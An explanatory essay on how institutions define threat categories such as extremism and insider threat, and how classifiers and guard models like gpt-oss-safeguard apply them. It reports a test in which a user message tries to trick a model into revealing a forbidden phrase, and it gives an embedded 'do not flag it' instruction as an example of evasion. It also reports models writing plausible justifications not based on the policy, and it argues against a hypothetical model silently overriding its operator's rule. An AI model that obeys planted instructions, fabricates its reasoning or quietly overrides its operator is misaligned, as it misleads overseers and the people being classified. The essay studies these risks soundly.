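# Who defines the threat: institutional categories in AI classifiers for extremism, insider threat and fraud

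## How an institution's threat category becomes a classifier's output

Government agencies, employers and online platforms use classifiers to find people, acts and messages they regard as dangerous. A classifier is a program that assigns a case, such as a social media post, a benefit claim or a record of one employee's logins, to a class. An agency may want to find welfare fraud, an employer may want to find insider threats (staff who misuse their access to harm the organisation), and a platform may want to find extremist posts. Each of these is a *threat category*, a class of people, acts or content that an institution wants to find. The *category definition* is the written rule for what belongs in that class.

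Older classifiers learned such categories from thousands of sorted examples. Many newer ones are large language models, which can take the definition itself as input. Either way, people at the institution define the category first, and later choices can shift its boundary without anyone changing the written rule. "Extremist content" on Facebook and Instagram is a good example because Meta, which owns both, publishes its rule, and the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, has described in detail how Meta applied it.

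### From purpose to action

An institution first chooses a purpose, and its definition of a threat depends on that purpose. Meta's nearest equivalent to a rule on extremism is its *Dangerous organisations and individuals* policy, which covers terrorism, organised hate and large-scale crime. The policy's stated aim is to prevent "real-world harm". Keeping users comfortable or helping police build a case would each call for a different definition.

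The company's policy staff then write the definition. Meta classes a non-state actor as terrorist if it engages in, advocates or substantially supports planned violence in pursuit of a political, religious or ideological aim. The violence must harm or threaten civilians and be intended to coerce or influence a population or government. The words "non-state actor" exclude states that do the same things. The US government also influences the category, because Meta's top tier of banned groups includes those the government designates as foreign terrorist organisations or global terrorists. Meta does not publish its full list, according to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024).

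Meta bars users from glorifying, supporting or representing a top-tier group on its list, but lets them report on, neutrally discuss or condemn one. When a user's intent is unclear, Meta removes the post by default, so it has decided how to treat ambiguous posts before any reviewer or model sees them. Such policies can be long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policies as a whole and 3,014 in those of Bluesky, a smaller network.

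A rule of that length needs examples to make its meaning precise. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's process. Policy makers label a few hundred representative cases themselves, and these seed cases become the standard of correctness. (A *label* is the category that a person, a rule or a model records for one example.) The policy team then spends a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. From then on, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label, and if the seed cases conflict with the written rule, the seed cases take precedence.

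The choice of which posts to label matters as much as the labelling. Majumdar and colleagues drew 4,000 Bluesky posts in four batches of 1,000 and checked them for all kinds of harm, not only extremism. They judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's moderators or software had already flagged and 34.6% of the unflagged posts that most resembled the flagged ones. A team that took its examples of harm from past removals and treated everything else as harmless would teach its classifier to miss the same kinds of unsafe posts that moderation had missed.

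People also differ over labels. The usual check is *annotator agreement*, how often labellers give the same label. Researchers often report it as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Two of the Bluesky study's researchers labelled every post and reached a kappa of 0.813, which is high. But when two of them judged which of two AI models had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, kappa fell to 0.27. Agreement on the easy posts, which are the majority, is weak evidence of agreement on the contested ones, where a category like extremism causes trouble. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels capture the *construct*, the unobservable thing they are supposed to stand for, such as a wish to promote violence. The degree to which they do is their *construct validity*.

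Engineers now put the definition into a model, by training it on the labels, by writing the policy into its prompt, or both. The model typically returns a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a flag. Liu and colleagues write the rule this way: flag the content when

P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. They set τ on a separate batch of labelled cases, to hit a target for precision, recall or cost. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that truly fall under the category definition. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. On the random Bluesky posts, the platform's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12: it accused nobody wrongly and missed nearly nine violations in ten. Google's Gemini 3.5, working from the policy text, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. (Only about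 27 of those posts were violations, so the figures are rough.)

Engineering can't settle which of the two is better. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities and the *operator*, the agency, employer or platform that deploys the model and gives it its task, thinks a missed extremist post is nine times as bad as a wrongful flag. The threshold that minimizes expected harm, by that weighting, is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the classifier will flag even posts that are 85% likely to be innocent. Someone reading only the category definition couldn't tell this. Some models come with a threshold already set. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, has a threshold of 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of four moderation systems. With models that reason before they answer, changing the threshold can have much less effect, because the scores cluster near 0 and 1. On one of Meta's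 internal tasks, Liu and colleagues could reach 90% precision only by letting recall drop to 0.05. When they had the model make a first decision, review the evidence and decide again, recall at the same precision rose to 0.59.

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post breaks a rule and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The technology then learns from the reviewers' decisions, so an error in applying the rule can become training data. Meta told the Oversight Board that it treats every violation of its dangerous-organisations policy as severe, so the account receives heavier "strikes" and the user can lose it sooner. Meta is now automating more of this process. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff remain in charge of writing policies,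 training and checking the models, and making the gravest decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

### Three ways for a definition to enter a model

The oldest method conveys the institution's category through labels alone. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them according to a policy, and train a classifier on the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It infers a boundary from what the flagged examples have in common. If the institution narrows its definition of extremism, the classifier keeps applying the old one until someone relabels the examples and retrains it.

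A supplier can also build the definition into a *guard model*, a language model that sorts content or actions into allowed and disallowed under a policy. The supplier trains the model on a *taxonomy*, the full set of categories it can assign, so the operator gets software with the categories already defined. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose default taxonomy has 28 categories, three of them under the heading "Extremism". One covers terrorism and violent extremism. Another covers incitement to riots, "illegal assemblies" and other acts meant to severely disrupt social order. The third covers radical ideologies that advocate violence, hatred or "the overthrow of established systems".

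A call to join a peaceful march that the police have banned would not count as terrorism under Meta's policy, which expressly allows peaceful advocacy of political outcomes. Under Alibaba's wording it could count as extremism, depending on what the local government has made illegal. An operator anywhere who installs the model and keeps the defaults adopts that wording, perhaps without reading it. The training labels came from other language models applying the same taxonomy. Where the new labels reversed the original ones, the developers discarded some of the conflicting examples, about 10% of the data. Those were presumably cases where reasonable standards differ.

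Some guard models make the category behind a flag hard to recover. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns three yes-or-no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. *Policy Over Purpose* notes that WildGuard does not attribute these answers to any category of harm. Other guard models, such as YuFeng-XGuard, let the operator override the built-in list with instructions that add, widen or narrow categories while the model runs. A model that accepts a new definition may still have low *definition adherence*, the degree to which its labels follow the supplied definition rather than the meaning it learned earlier. Majumdar and colleagues found Meta's Llama Guard hard to steer away from the taxonomy it was trained on.

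In the remaining route, the operator supplies a written policy with every request. Nvidia's Nemotron guard model takes this route only in part. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), the operator can pass in a free-form policy or a custom taxonomy, and the model otherwise uses its default. The purest example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which also has the most detailed account from its makers.

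### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 as a research preview, in two sizes, 120b and 20b, which anyone may download and modify. The model takes a policy and the content to classify under it, and returns its classification and its reasoning. The developer who deploys it chooses the policy and decides whether and how to act on the result. In principle, a platform could run the same posts under Meta's definition of terrorism and then under Alibaba's definition of extremism, and get two sets of flags without retraining the model.

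OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on three tests. In the hardest test, the testers gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as accurate only if it matched OpenAI's reference labels for every policy. The other two tests use F1, a score combining precision and recall.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
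|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (before the extra training) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score below half on this test and still apply each policy correctly most of the time. If it were right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI gives no figure for single policies in this test, so the true rate for each is unknown. Still, an operator who wants one model to sort posts into extremism, threats, hate and other categories at once should expect at least one wrong answer on a large share of hard cases, at least with models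 of that date. The extra training helped, raising the larger model's score by about 14 points. The reference labels are OpenAI's own, so the test measures agreement with the company's reading of its policies, not the quality of the policies themselves.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that the model is slow and expensive to run over all of a platform's content. With its internal version, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out which content deserves a closer look. A post that these classifiers pass over is never checked against the written policy.

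The technical report also warns that the reasoning can include made-up content and language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their own models, which under training pressure wrote plausible justifications for the expected label without basing them on the policy. A plausible explanation of why a post is extremist therefore gives an official some evidence of how the model reached that label, but does not prove that it applied the definition.

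Some operators may not write their own policy even when they are free to. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies on teenage safety, formatted as prompts for the model, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A small firm that pastes them in is again using its supplier's definitions, though it can now read and edit them.

### Whose instructions count

A *principal* is a party whose instructions a model is meant to follow. The usual principals are, in order of rank, the developer that trained the model, the operator that deploys it and the user who types to it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on conflicting messages so that system messages override developer messages, and developer messages override user messages, but the model doesn't always follow this ranking. In one test, the system message forbade a phrase unless a secret condition was met, and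 a user message tried to trick the model into saying it. The larger version resisted in about 73% of trials and the smaller in about 51%. OpenAI considers these failures less important because the public isn't supposed to talk to the model.

The person whose post, claim or login record is under review is usually not a principal, and the model treats their words as material to classify. If a post contains the sentence "this is satire, do not flag it", the model may weigh the sentence as evidence but should not obey it, because extremists could otherwise avoid being flagged by adding the same line. The people with the most to lose from a category therefore have no say inside the system that applies it, and have to object outside it, through an appeal, a court or an oversight body.

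### Misapplied categories and bad ones

Such objections come in two kinds, and the Oversight Board has dealt with a clear example of each.

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for girls. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), a user started to report the post but never finished, which was enough to trigger a classifier that scored the post as a possible violation. A reviewer then removed it as "praise" of a terrorist organisation, and Meta restricted the administrator's account. A second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The post then joined a queue for probable mistakes, which had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers, and nobody looked at it. Once the Board took up the case, Meta restored the post and conceded that its policy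 had allowed news reporting all along, which means the category was *misapplied* under the institution's own rule.

In the "shaheed" case, by contrast, Meta's staff were applying the category correctly, but the Oversight Board judged the category itself to be bad. The Arabic word often translates as "martyr", but people also use it for accident victims, for civilians killed in war and as a given name. Meta presumed that anyone who called a designated person "shaheed" was praising them, and it did not allow its usual exceptions for news and neutral discussion. A reviewer who deleted a neutral news report for using the word this way was therefore following the rule. By Meta's account, the word probably led to more removals than any other on its platforms. The Board distinguished posts that broke the rule only because of Meta's presumption from posts about people who were not designated, which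 Meta had removed by mistake.

A minority of the Board's members would have kept the ban or loosened it less, because terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers and nobody had good data on the harm or on the number of wrongful removals. The Board's evidence was suggestive at best. Of more than 12,000 public posts reviewed after the attacks of October 2023, only two supported Hamas, but the sample could not include posts that Meta had already taken down. Meta changed the rule, and its *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports the Board's finding that the daily number of posts containing the word and drawing more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. That figure shows that more speech got through, but not how much of it was harmless.

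The two faults can also occur together, because a vague or overbroad definition leads to misapplications. Meta's 2022 definition of "praise" included speaking positively about a designated group, and the Oversight Board said it could see why two reviewers had read a cheerful news item as praise.

A misapplied category and a flawed category need different remedies, and the standard tests of a classifier detect only the first. Before Meta lets an AI system enforce a rule, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, which is a sensible way to catch misapplied categories. But in 2023, a model that deleted every post calling a designated person "shaheed" would have passed, because Meta's rule required the reviewers to do the same. Better models, more labels and a carefully tuned threshold would only have made the removals more consistent. Someone had to challenge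 the category itself. Meta had been reviewing the rule since 2020 without agreeing on a replacement, and it eventually asked an outside body.

Most agencies and employers have no such body to ask, and people disagree about whether they need one. They differ over who may question the institution's category. Some think the institution alone should set it, subject to the law, and that nobody else should second-guess it. Others would give a right of challenge to those who test the category as a measurement, to the people it classifies, or to the model that has to apply it.

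## The view that the institution should set the category and the model apply it

The simplest answer is that the institution should decide, within the law, what counts as extremism, insider threat or fraud, and the model should find the cases that fit. Supporters of this view argue that the institution should decide because someone is accountable for its mistakes, whereas a model can't be held accountable. They can hold this view even if they think institutions often define threats badly.

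### The argument from accountability

A bank might treat copying client files in the month before resigning as a sign of insider threat. An employee who thinks the rule is unfair can complain to the manager who wrote it or take the bank to an employment tribunal, and the bank's owners can replace its managers. A ministry that defines benefit fraud answers to voters and courts. None of these people can sack, sue or vote out a language model. They could take action against its developer, but the developer didn't write the bank's rule and may not know it exists.

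Critics of AI moderation often share this premise. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, so they should only assist people who can.

Written rules are also predictable, as long as the model follows them. Suppose a model treats the ministry's definition of fraud as too broad and quietly passes the claims it classifies as innocent. A claimant can't look up that exception, an appeals officer can't tell whether the decision followed the rule, and the next version of the model may drop the exception. The exception would also hide the harm the rule does. Meta could tell the Oversight Board that "shaheed" probably led to more removals than any other word only because its reviewers had enforced the ban. If a model had silently spared the neutral posts, it would have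 helped those users but made a bad rule harder to notice.

Different places also need different rules. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that technology companies founded in 2017, points out in its report on defining terrorist content (GIFCT, 2021) that instructions for making explosives are ordinary reading on forums about fireworks, hunting or military training. A children's game would need a different rule. If a supplier built its own view into a model that thousands of operators use, it would be governing people in many countries who never chose it. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, fear a milder version of this, in which platforms drift towards whatever standard rules the models handle well. They compare it to the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, which pushed local stations towards mainstream norms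 regardless of what their own audiences wanted.

### How GIFCT set about defining terrorist content

The argument assumes that institutions take some care over their definitions. GIFCT left an unusually full record of what that involves.

GIFCT runs a shared database of hashes, numerical fingerprints of images and videos. Nobody can reconstruct the original from its hash. When a member company removes a terrorist video, it can upload the hash with a label, and other members can search their own platforms for matches. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match. Hash matching is much simpler than a language model, but the members still have to agree on what belongs in the database.

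The database originally covered content from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After the Christchurch attack in 2019, it also began to include material that attackers had made during a few specific attacks. By July 2021 it covered about 320,000 images and videos, and 93% of the hashes related to UN-listed groups, mainly the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The manifestos of the men who attacked Oslo in 2011 and Christchurch and El Paso in 2019 didn't qualify. None of the three men belonged to a listed group, and the database didn't accept PDFs, the usual format for manifestos. The El Paso gunman had cited the Christchurch manifesto as his inspiration.

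GIFCT interviewed every member company, commissioned a human rights assessment and invited outside proposals. It published five of the proposals in a volume with a framework by the academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole. The proposals conflict, which makes the volume more useful than a finished policy would have been.

### Lists of designated groups

One advantage of a list is that anyone can read it. Byman and Meserole note that it also lets a company act without imposing its own values and gives the company a way to deflect criticism.

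But a list of groups doesn't cover people who belong to none, and many recent attackers acted alone or within loose online networks. Lists are also slow to change. Britain banned the neo-Nazi Feuerkrieg Division in 2020, after the group had announced that it was disbanding. *Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* (Risius, Blasiak and colleagues, 2021), one of the five proposals, cites work by Byman and Meserole which found that no affordable list could be fair across ideologies, apply worldwide and stay up to date all at once.

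Lists also catch people and material they shouldn't. Some governments have listed journalists, activist networks and opposition parties, and matching a group's logo can flag a professor's lecture slides. These errors are serious because being formally labeled a terrorist group often brings legal penalties, removal from platforms and loss of financial services, according to an article on the security news site HSToday.

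Byman and Meserole recommended a wider list, drawing on selected democracies, companies, researchers and civil society. That would cover more far-right and separatist groups, but someone would have to decide which countries count as democratic, and civil society lists often include groups that are hateful but not violent. Hedayah, a counter-extremism centre in Abu Dhabi, compared the strategies of 36 countries and found their definitions inconsistent even within regions, so a company can't simply copy the average government. Twenty countries called for moderating or removing online content, and 13 mentioned human rights or free speech online. Hedayah advised companies to write their own definitions.

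### Lists of behaviours and content

The alternative is to ask what a post does, whoever made it. Byman and Meserole sorted content into four tiers:

1. depicting or coordinating terrorist or extremist violence
2. promoting or calling for it
3. promoting an extremist ideology without calling for violence
4. promoting hateful or dehumanising ideas

An anonymous manifesto urging racial murder would fall into tier two without any need for a list of designated groups. The lower tiers, however, can include ordinary political speech. The scheme's example for tier four is a tweet by Michael Flynn, a former Trump administration official, that fear of Muslims is "rational". The scheme would therefore require a clear link to a designated group before anything from the lower two tiers entered the database, so these tiers still depend on the list. Even the classification of a plain call for violence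 can depend on it. A threat against a private person would count as terrorist content if it came from the Hammerskins, a violent skinhead group, but not if it came from an angry neighbour.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, went further and classified everything that violent extremists share. It studied 208 white-supremacist channels on Telegram, with over a million messages, and found that the largest share of the material was non-violent and came from no particular group. Much of it was racist memes and music, but the channels also shared classical art and photographs of beautiful women. The Christchurch attacker had saved a video that a stranger had posted on Facebook, showing the inside of a mosque, and the institute classes the video as non-violent instructional material in its chart.

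A list of behaviours narrow enough to exclude non-violent material misses much of what draws people in, while a broad one includes the stranger with the mosque video. The institute recognised this danger and suggested that non-violent material should prompt closer investigation, not automatic removal. An academic group discussing *The Great Replacement*, a French book that influenced the Christchurch attacker, would then be treated differently from a nationalist group promoting it. That's sensible, but the decision then depends on judging the people who share the book, which was already the hard part.

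### Graded scales

Risius and colleagues wanted to replace the yes-or-no question with four levels, which a platform would assign by looking for cues in a group's beliefs, behaviour and internal dynamics. The version in the GIFCT volume includes a tentative ranking of real organisations, from which these are a selection:

| Level | Typical cues | Sample organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Partisanship | Us-against-them identity, peaceful campaigning | Scottish National Party, Tea Party movement, One Nation, Traditionalist Worker Party |
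| 1. Fringe | Belief in the group's own superiority, denigration of outsiders | Bharatiya Janata Party, Democratic Socialists of America, Westboro Baptist Church |
| 2. Violent extremism | Systematic dehumanisation, selective violence | Oath Keepers, Antifa, Animal Liberation Front |
| 3. Terrorism | Organised physical violence, glorified martyrdom | Al-Qaeda, Ku Klux Klan, Earth Liberation Front |

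The ranking puts the Bharatiya Janata Party, which was governing India at the time, a level above the Traditionalist Worker Party, an American neo-Nazi group. It lists the neo-Nazi group under "non-extremism", beside the Scottish nationalists. It also lists two loyalist paramilitary groups from Northern Ireland under their enemy, the Irish Republican Army. A network of more than 20 researchers and campaigners advised on the ranking and disagreed over some cases. Their ratings of the conspiracy movement QAnon ranged from level 0 to level 2.

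Better research would fix some of this, but the definition has a deeper problem. The scale measures distance from what is normal in a region, so a movement can be rated less extreme because it has become popular. The Australian party One Nation won 10.27% of the Senate vote in Queensland in 2019, about double its national result. The proposal suggests that the party may count as partisan in Queensland, though it would be fringe nationally. A scale like this tends to miss hostility that the majority shares and to label too many unpopular minorities extreme, a risk its designers recognised when they said they didn't want to stigmatise radical vegans. It also gives platforms a reason to monitor lawful parties in case they turn violent later.

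The designers disagreed about how far local norms should count. One example was a Ugandan minister who spoke in favour of the death penalty for some homosexual acts. Some designers would let a platform reclassify such speech as partisan in places where it was mainstream, provided the platform said so openly. The Australian Muslim Advocacy Network, which helped write the proposal, objected that no platform should do this for dehumanising speech anywhere.

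GIFCT adopted none of these schemes in full. It announced three additions to its database: attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and links that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism had already flagged. It chose them partly because they were easy to define and explain. They leave out most of the memes and music, but companies can explain why an item is in the database and critics can dispute the reason.

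### The policy as the instruction

An institution that has defined a category carefully still has to convey that definition to the model accurately. One way is *policy-as-prompt*, in which the operator puts the written policy into the model's instructions. Its advocates like it because nobody has to relabel old examples when the policy changes. For example, an institution that wants to exempt news reports from its rule on extremism can do so immediately by adding a sentence to the policy.

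Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, also say that putting the policy in a prompt makes the rules easier to inspect. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it, which an outside reviewer could read. Reviewers could not read a policy this way when it was spread across thousands of labels.

Their own experiment, however, weakens the claim that a written rule guarantees even treatment. They took 2,115 requests that users of a music service had typed to create playlists, which moderators had labelled, and had a small OpenAI model sort them under differently worded versions of the same policies. A version with altered punctuation and a shortened version had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but gave different answers on some of the requests. An institution could therefore change only the punctuation of its policy, see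 almost no change in overall accuracy, and flag different people. This also makes the log harder to keep, since a trivial edit may matter. The model dates from 2024 and the reported categories didn't include extremism, so the size of the effect in a current system is uncertain.

Responsibility for a wrongful flag can also be unclear. The fault might lie in the policy's wording, how the model applied it, or both, and the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the supplier can each blame the others.

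### Whose rules rank first

Neumann and colleagues pressed the objection further in July 2026. They grant that editing a sentence is easier than retraining a model, but the developer's instructions still outrank the community's. A history forum might tell its model to leave wartime propaganda posters alone, while a higher-ranking instruction classifies them as hate. Instructions that volunteers don't control can therefore override rules they believe are firm.

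They also worry about the effects on the community. Moderators may hide the prompt so that users can't get around it, or reword their rules to suit the model. Moderators who stop judging cases themselves lose the knowledge that made their judgement good. The paper is short and relies on earlier research rather than an experiment of its own, so it shows that these things could happen but not how often they do.

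Palla and colleagues wrote 17 months earlier, so they weren't replying, but their recommendations could form the basis of a reply. They recommend testing several wordings of a policy before using it and keeping a library of difficult cases, such as satire and local references, to test the model on. These tests could reveal a clash with the developer's rules before it affected anyone. An operator can also run an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines and write every instruction itself, though the developer's training still shapes how the model interprets them.

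A defender of the institution's authority can accept much of the critique. If a developer's hidden rules override the community's, the community has too little control, and giving the model more discretion would leave it with even less. The loss of human judgement is harder to answer, because a good log and a good test set don't replace moderators who know their community.

### What would count against the view

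The case for deferring to an institution fails where no accountable person reviews the category. An agency that installs a guard model with the supplier's default definitions and never reads them has nobody who can defend them. GIFCT's database had a similar gap in 2021. A company could mark another's hash as a mistake, but it was up to the company that uploaded it to check for such marks. Meanwhile, the error could affect the same user on several platforms.

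Secret categories are the other problem. GIFCT holds no original images, so an outsider with the whole database couldn't tell a beheading from a news photograph. Byman and Meserole called for regular audits by independent experts, because without them nobody could know whether the database was biased. Fraudsters and extremists adapt to rules they can read, which can justify keeping a definition from the public but not from a court or an auditor.

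Publishing the policy may not be enough to show how the model reached a result. An example prompt from Liu and colleagues includes the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count along with the post. Someone who reads only the policy can't tell whether a user's country affected the result.

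## The view that a threat category must be tested as a measurement

An employer that treats copying client files before a resignation as a sign of insider threat has made both a rule and a factual claim, that people who do this are more likely than their colleagues to harm the firm. The employer has the authority to make the rule, but that authority doesn't make the claim true. Supporters of the measurement view therefore think that anyone with suitable evidence may challenge a threat category, even one that is lawful, carefully written and published in full.

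### Labels and what they stand for

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this argument from the social sciences into computing. They distinguish a construct, the thing a system is meant to measure, from its operationalisation, the observable stand-in it uses. Some American health systems, for example, wanted to offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of a patient's care as the stand-in for need. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had received less care, so a model could predict costs very accurately and still choose the wrong patients. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for help were Black.

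The same thing can happen with any classifier that learns from labels. Let C = 1 if an employee is really stealing data, L = 1 if the employee's record carries the label "insider threat", and x be everything the classifier can see. Training on the labels leads the classifier towards this quantity:

P(L = 1 | x) = P(L = 1 | C = 1, x) · P(C = 1 | x) + P(L = 1 | C = 0, x) · P(C = 0 | x)

The employer wants P(C = 1 | x), the probability that an employee with record x steals data. Investigators' labels instead give the probability that such an employee is accused, which also depends on how often investigators catch thieves with that kind of record and how often they accuse innocent people. Suppose 1% of staff steal data in both sales and engineering, and investigators accuse nobody wrongly, but they catch every thief in sales and only one in ten in engineering. A classifier that learned the labels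 perfectly would rate a salesperson as ten times as risky as an engineer. Testing it on new labels from the same investigators would not reveal the error, however many labels there were.

Psychologists had met this problem long before. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagined checking a test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of rigidity. One patient doesn't count them, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the test or the psychiatrist is wrong.

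They proposed spelling out what else should be true if the test measures the trait, and called these expected relations a nomological network. The tester then checks them one by one, and has to give up the claim if the predictions keep failing.

### Testing an insider-threat category

Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, five of which translate readily into tests of an insider-threat category.

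*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. An employer could check this for its insider threat category by listing the ways staff have harmed it or similar firms, then comparing the list with its labelled cases. If every case involves a large download, the category leaves out the engineer who photographs a screen. It also includes things outside the construct if some cases involve nothing on the list.

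A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other sound measures of the same construct. The employer could ask investigators to examine a sample of staff without seeing the detector's scores, then compare their findings with the scores. Agreement would be weak evidence of validity unless the investigators used different evidence from the detector. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that it would probably agree with other scores that do the same, but that this would be little evidence of how well any of them measures crime.

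A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't pick up some other construct by mistake. The employer could test this by checking whether, among staff whom investigators have cleared, scores still rise with union activity, complaints to management or foreign travel. A very close match with an expected group can also be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Similarly, a threat score that almost perfectly picked out people who had handed in their notice would measure resignation rather than threat.

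*Predictive validity* requires scores to predict related outcomes that played no part in producing them. The employer could record everyone's score, wait a year and check whether files that turned up at competitors came more often from high-scoring staff. Unlike the usual test on held-out labels, this one uses an outcome from outside the labelling process. It's awkward to run because an employer that acts on the scores during the year may prevent the thefts it was waiting to count.

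*Consequential validity* concerns the effects of using the measure. An employer could introduce the detector in some offices before others and compare their resignations, thefts and internal reports of wrongdoing. Such effects can be serious. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved lie-detector cases that left the officers involved practically suspended, some for years, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

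Jacobs and Wallach treat the consequences of a measurement as part of its validity because measuring people can change what they do. When schools rank teachers by test scores, for example, teachers teach to the test. Similarly, staff who learn that contacting the compliance office raises their threat score may stop contacting it. Whether such effects belong under validity is debatable, since misusing a thermometer doesn't make it less accurate, but an employer should want to know about them either way.

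### What happens when the definition widens

A hypothetical firm has 10,000 staff, ten of whom are stealing data. Its detector finds 90% of the people who meet the firm's definition of insider threat and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The firm then widens the definition to include 50 other employees who have spoken to reporters, and the error rates stay the same.

| | Data theft only | Data theft or speaking to reporters |
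|---|---|---|
| Staff who fall under the definition | 10 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 54 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 100 | about 99 |
| All flagged | about 109 | about 153 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 35% |
| Data thieves found | 9 | 9 |

Precision has more than quadrupled, but the firm has caught no more thieves. Thieves now make up about 6% of the people flagged, down from 8%, because the flagged group now also includes some 45 people who spoke to reporters.

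The detector could get worse at finding theft without any change in its overall error rates. Suppose it found all 50 people who had spoken to reporters but only four of the ten thieves. It would still have found 54 of 60 people, or 90%. Calls to a newspaper may well be easier to spot than a careful theft, so a detector trained on the wider labels could come to miss more thefts in this way. The firm would notice only if it reported results for each kind of conduct separately.

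Speaking to reporters can do real damage, and a firm might have good reason to look for it. But the firm would have to justify the wider definition by the harm that leaks cause, and the rise in precision isn't evidence of that harm.

The figures are invented, but the National Research Council worked through a similar case for lie detectors. It imagined 10,000 employees of security agencies, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than it thought the polygraph could be in practice. CBS News reported that, at a setting that caught eight of the spies, 1,606 other employees would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. This proportion depended far more on the share of guilty people in the group than on the test's accuracy or threshold. The Council also thought that unauthorised disclosure of classified information, including "pillow talk", was probably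 far more common than espionage. An agency that put both in one category could therefore expect higher precision without catching any more spies.

Besides being hard to find, rare threats give a firm few cases for testing its detector. If a firm knows of ten thefts and its detector caught nine, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. This estimate also leaves out any thefts the firm never discovered.

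According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the Council wanted an impartial organisation with no responsibility for detecting deception to run a considerable part of the research. The Council left the trade-off between missed spies and wrongly accused staff to elected officials or their appointees. This is a modest version of the measurement view, since the testers can report that a category doesn't work but the institution still decides what to do about it.

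### Language models as measuring instruments

Anyone can create a new measure by typing a sentence into a language model, and many people don't test whether the measure works. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 separate tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase for the concept, with no definition. More than three quarters of the tasks included a check for convergent validity, usually against human labels, but other kinds of check were rare, and eight tasks had no reported validation. These were social scientists writing for journals that scrutinise methods, so a fraud office under pressure to show results is unlikely to do better. Desai and colleagues warn that a researcher who leaves a concept vague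 lets the model determine its meaning, which may be especially risky for a concept like "political extremism" that varies between cultures.

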